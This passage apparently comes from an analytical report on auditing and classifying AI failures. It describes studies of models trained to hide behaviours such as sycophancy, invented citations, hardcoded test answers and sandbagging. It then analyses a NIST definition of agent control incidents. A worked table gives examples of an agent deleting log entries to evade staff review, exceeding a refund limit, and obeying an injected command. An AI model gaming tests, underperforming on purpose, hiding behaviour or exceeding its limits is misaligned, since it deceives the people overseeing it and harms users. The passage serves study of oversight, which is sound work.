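Some of the planted behaviours would look like incompetence in an ordinary test. One group of models agreed with users' mistakes, so a tester who only counted factual errors could conclude that the models lacked knowledge. The auditor identified this agreement as a behaviour in 17 of 64 audits with ordinary chat and in 41 with Petri's summaries, even though Petri lowered the success rate overall. Another group invented citations when users asked for sources on AI safety, which is also a common fault in unmodified models.

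Evidence of a behaviour didn't always lead to the right diagnosis. One group of models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. A tool for examining the models' internal workings gave the auditors a strong clue by detecting signals about the format of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The honesty adjustment misled the auditors in other cases, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

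These success rates are probably a poor guide to how often an auditor would find a wrong goal that a system had acquired on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, making their models easier to audit. But they also trained the models to hide the behaviour, which the support agent has no need to do. The scoring was generous, since an auditor with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as successful. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a normal one.

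Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Human teams tried to identify the sandbagging models, but studying only the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough. A sandbagging model produces a low score that an evaluator would record as lost competence.

Auditors can therefore sometimes identify what a language model has been trained to do, but not reliably enough to justify a "wrong goal" box on a form. The evidence supports a more modest record, with separate entries for how well the system did its intended task and how much skill it showed when testers helped or instructed it. The shop would write "solves 45% of slow tickets, 90% when told to leave them open". It could add "seems to aim at closing tickets" as a possible explanation, and a later reader who disagreed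 would still have both figures. With those figures, the manager would also know in time that a more capable model might not help.

### NIST's definition of a control incident

NIST now has a separate category for some unwanted behaviour by agents. The category classifies events, which avoids the problem of attributing goals to the agents. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies published it on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review.

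An "SI control incident" (SI is the US government's new term for AI) occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must also compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to "define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". These limits can be "explicit or implicit". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a customer's message, the agencies treat the action as instructed.

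Suppose the shop lets its agent give refunds of up to $50 and keeps a log so that staff can check the agent's work. The definition would apply to some possible events as follows.

| What the agent does | Uninstructed? | Compromises a limit? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a $400 refund so that a customer will let it close a ticket | Yes | Yes, the refund limit | Yes, if significant |
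| Deletes complaints from the log so that staff won't reopen tickets | Yes | Yes, human oversight | Yes, if significant |
| Misplaces a decimal point and pays $400 instead of $40 | Yes | Yes, the refund limit | Yes, if significant |
| Obeys a command hidden in a customer's message and pays $400 | No | Yes, the refund limit | No |
| Closes a ticket while the parcel is missing, with no rule against it | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

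The first two events are competent but misdirected behaviour, and the definition captures them well. The shop could record the $400 refund without showing that the agent had a goal, let alone which one, and could do so even though the agent's closure rate had stayed at 96.5%. This is an advantage over the definition of robustness, under which the shop might have recorded steady performance.

The misplaced decimal point would also count as a control incident, although it is a plain mistake. The category therefore includes both wrong goals and lost competence, but only when the agent crosses a limit the operator has set. The shop would still have to investigate to tell which fault was responsible.

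The last event in the table is the support agent's actual fault. The agent closes tickets, as the shop authorised it to do, stays within its refund limit, leaves the log alone and contacts nobody it shouldn't. One could reply that the shop has an implicit policy against closing tickets while a customer's problem remains, and the word "implicit" gives this reply some support. In the National Law Review's reading, the test is whether the agent "departed from its mandate", and an agent told to resolve problems arguably did.

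But the definition covers only policies that define the scope of the task or ensure oversight. Closing tickets is within the scope of the agent's task, even if it chooses the wrong ones to close. If every result the operator would have disliked broke an implicit policy, nearly any poor answer could be a control incident, and the term would no longer single out losses of control. The agencies seem more likely to have intended the narrower reading, though they don't settle the point.

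The agencies also define an SI agent as a system that acts "in service of a specified goal". Like the "given" objectives in the AI RMF, a specified goal is one that people set, so the definition leaves out any goal the system acquired in training.

They also define a "near-miss" as an occurrence that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The shop could use this category if its payment software blocked the $400 refund at the last moment. The category would be harder to use for an agent that has so far closed every ticket without needing a large refund. Such an agent may be quite likely to try one when a customer refuses to accept anything less, but until then the shop has no occurrence to record.
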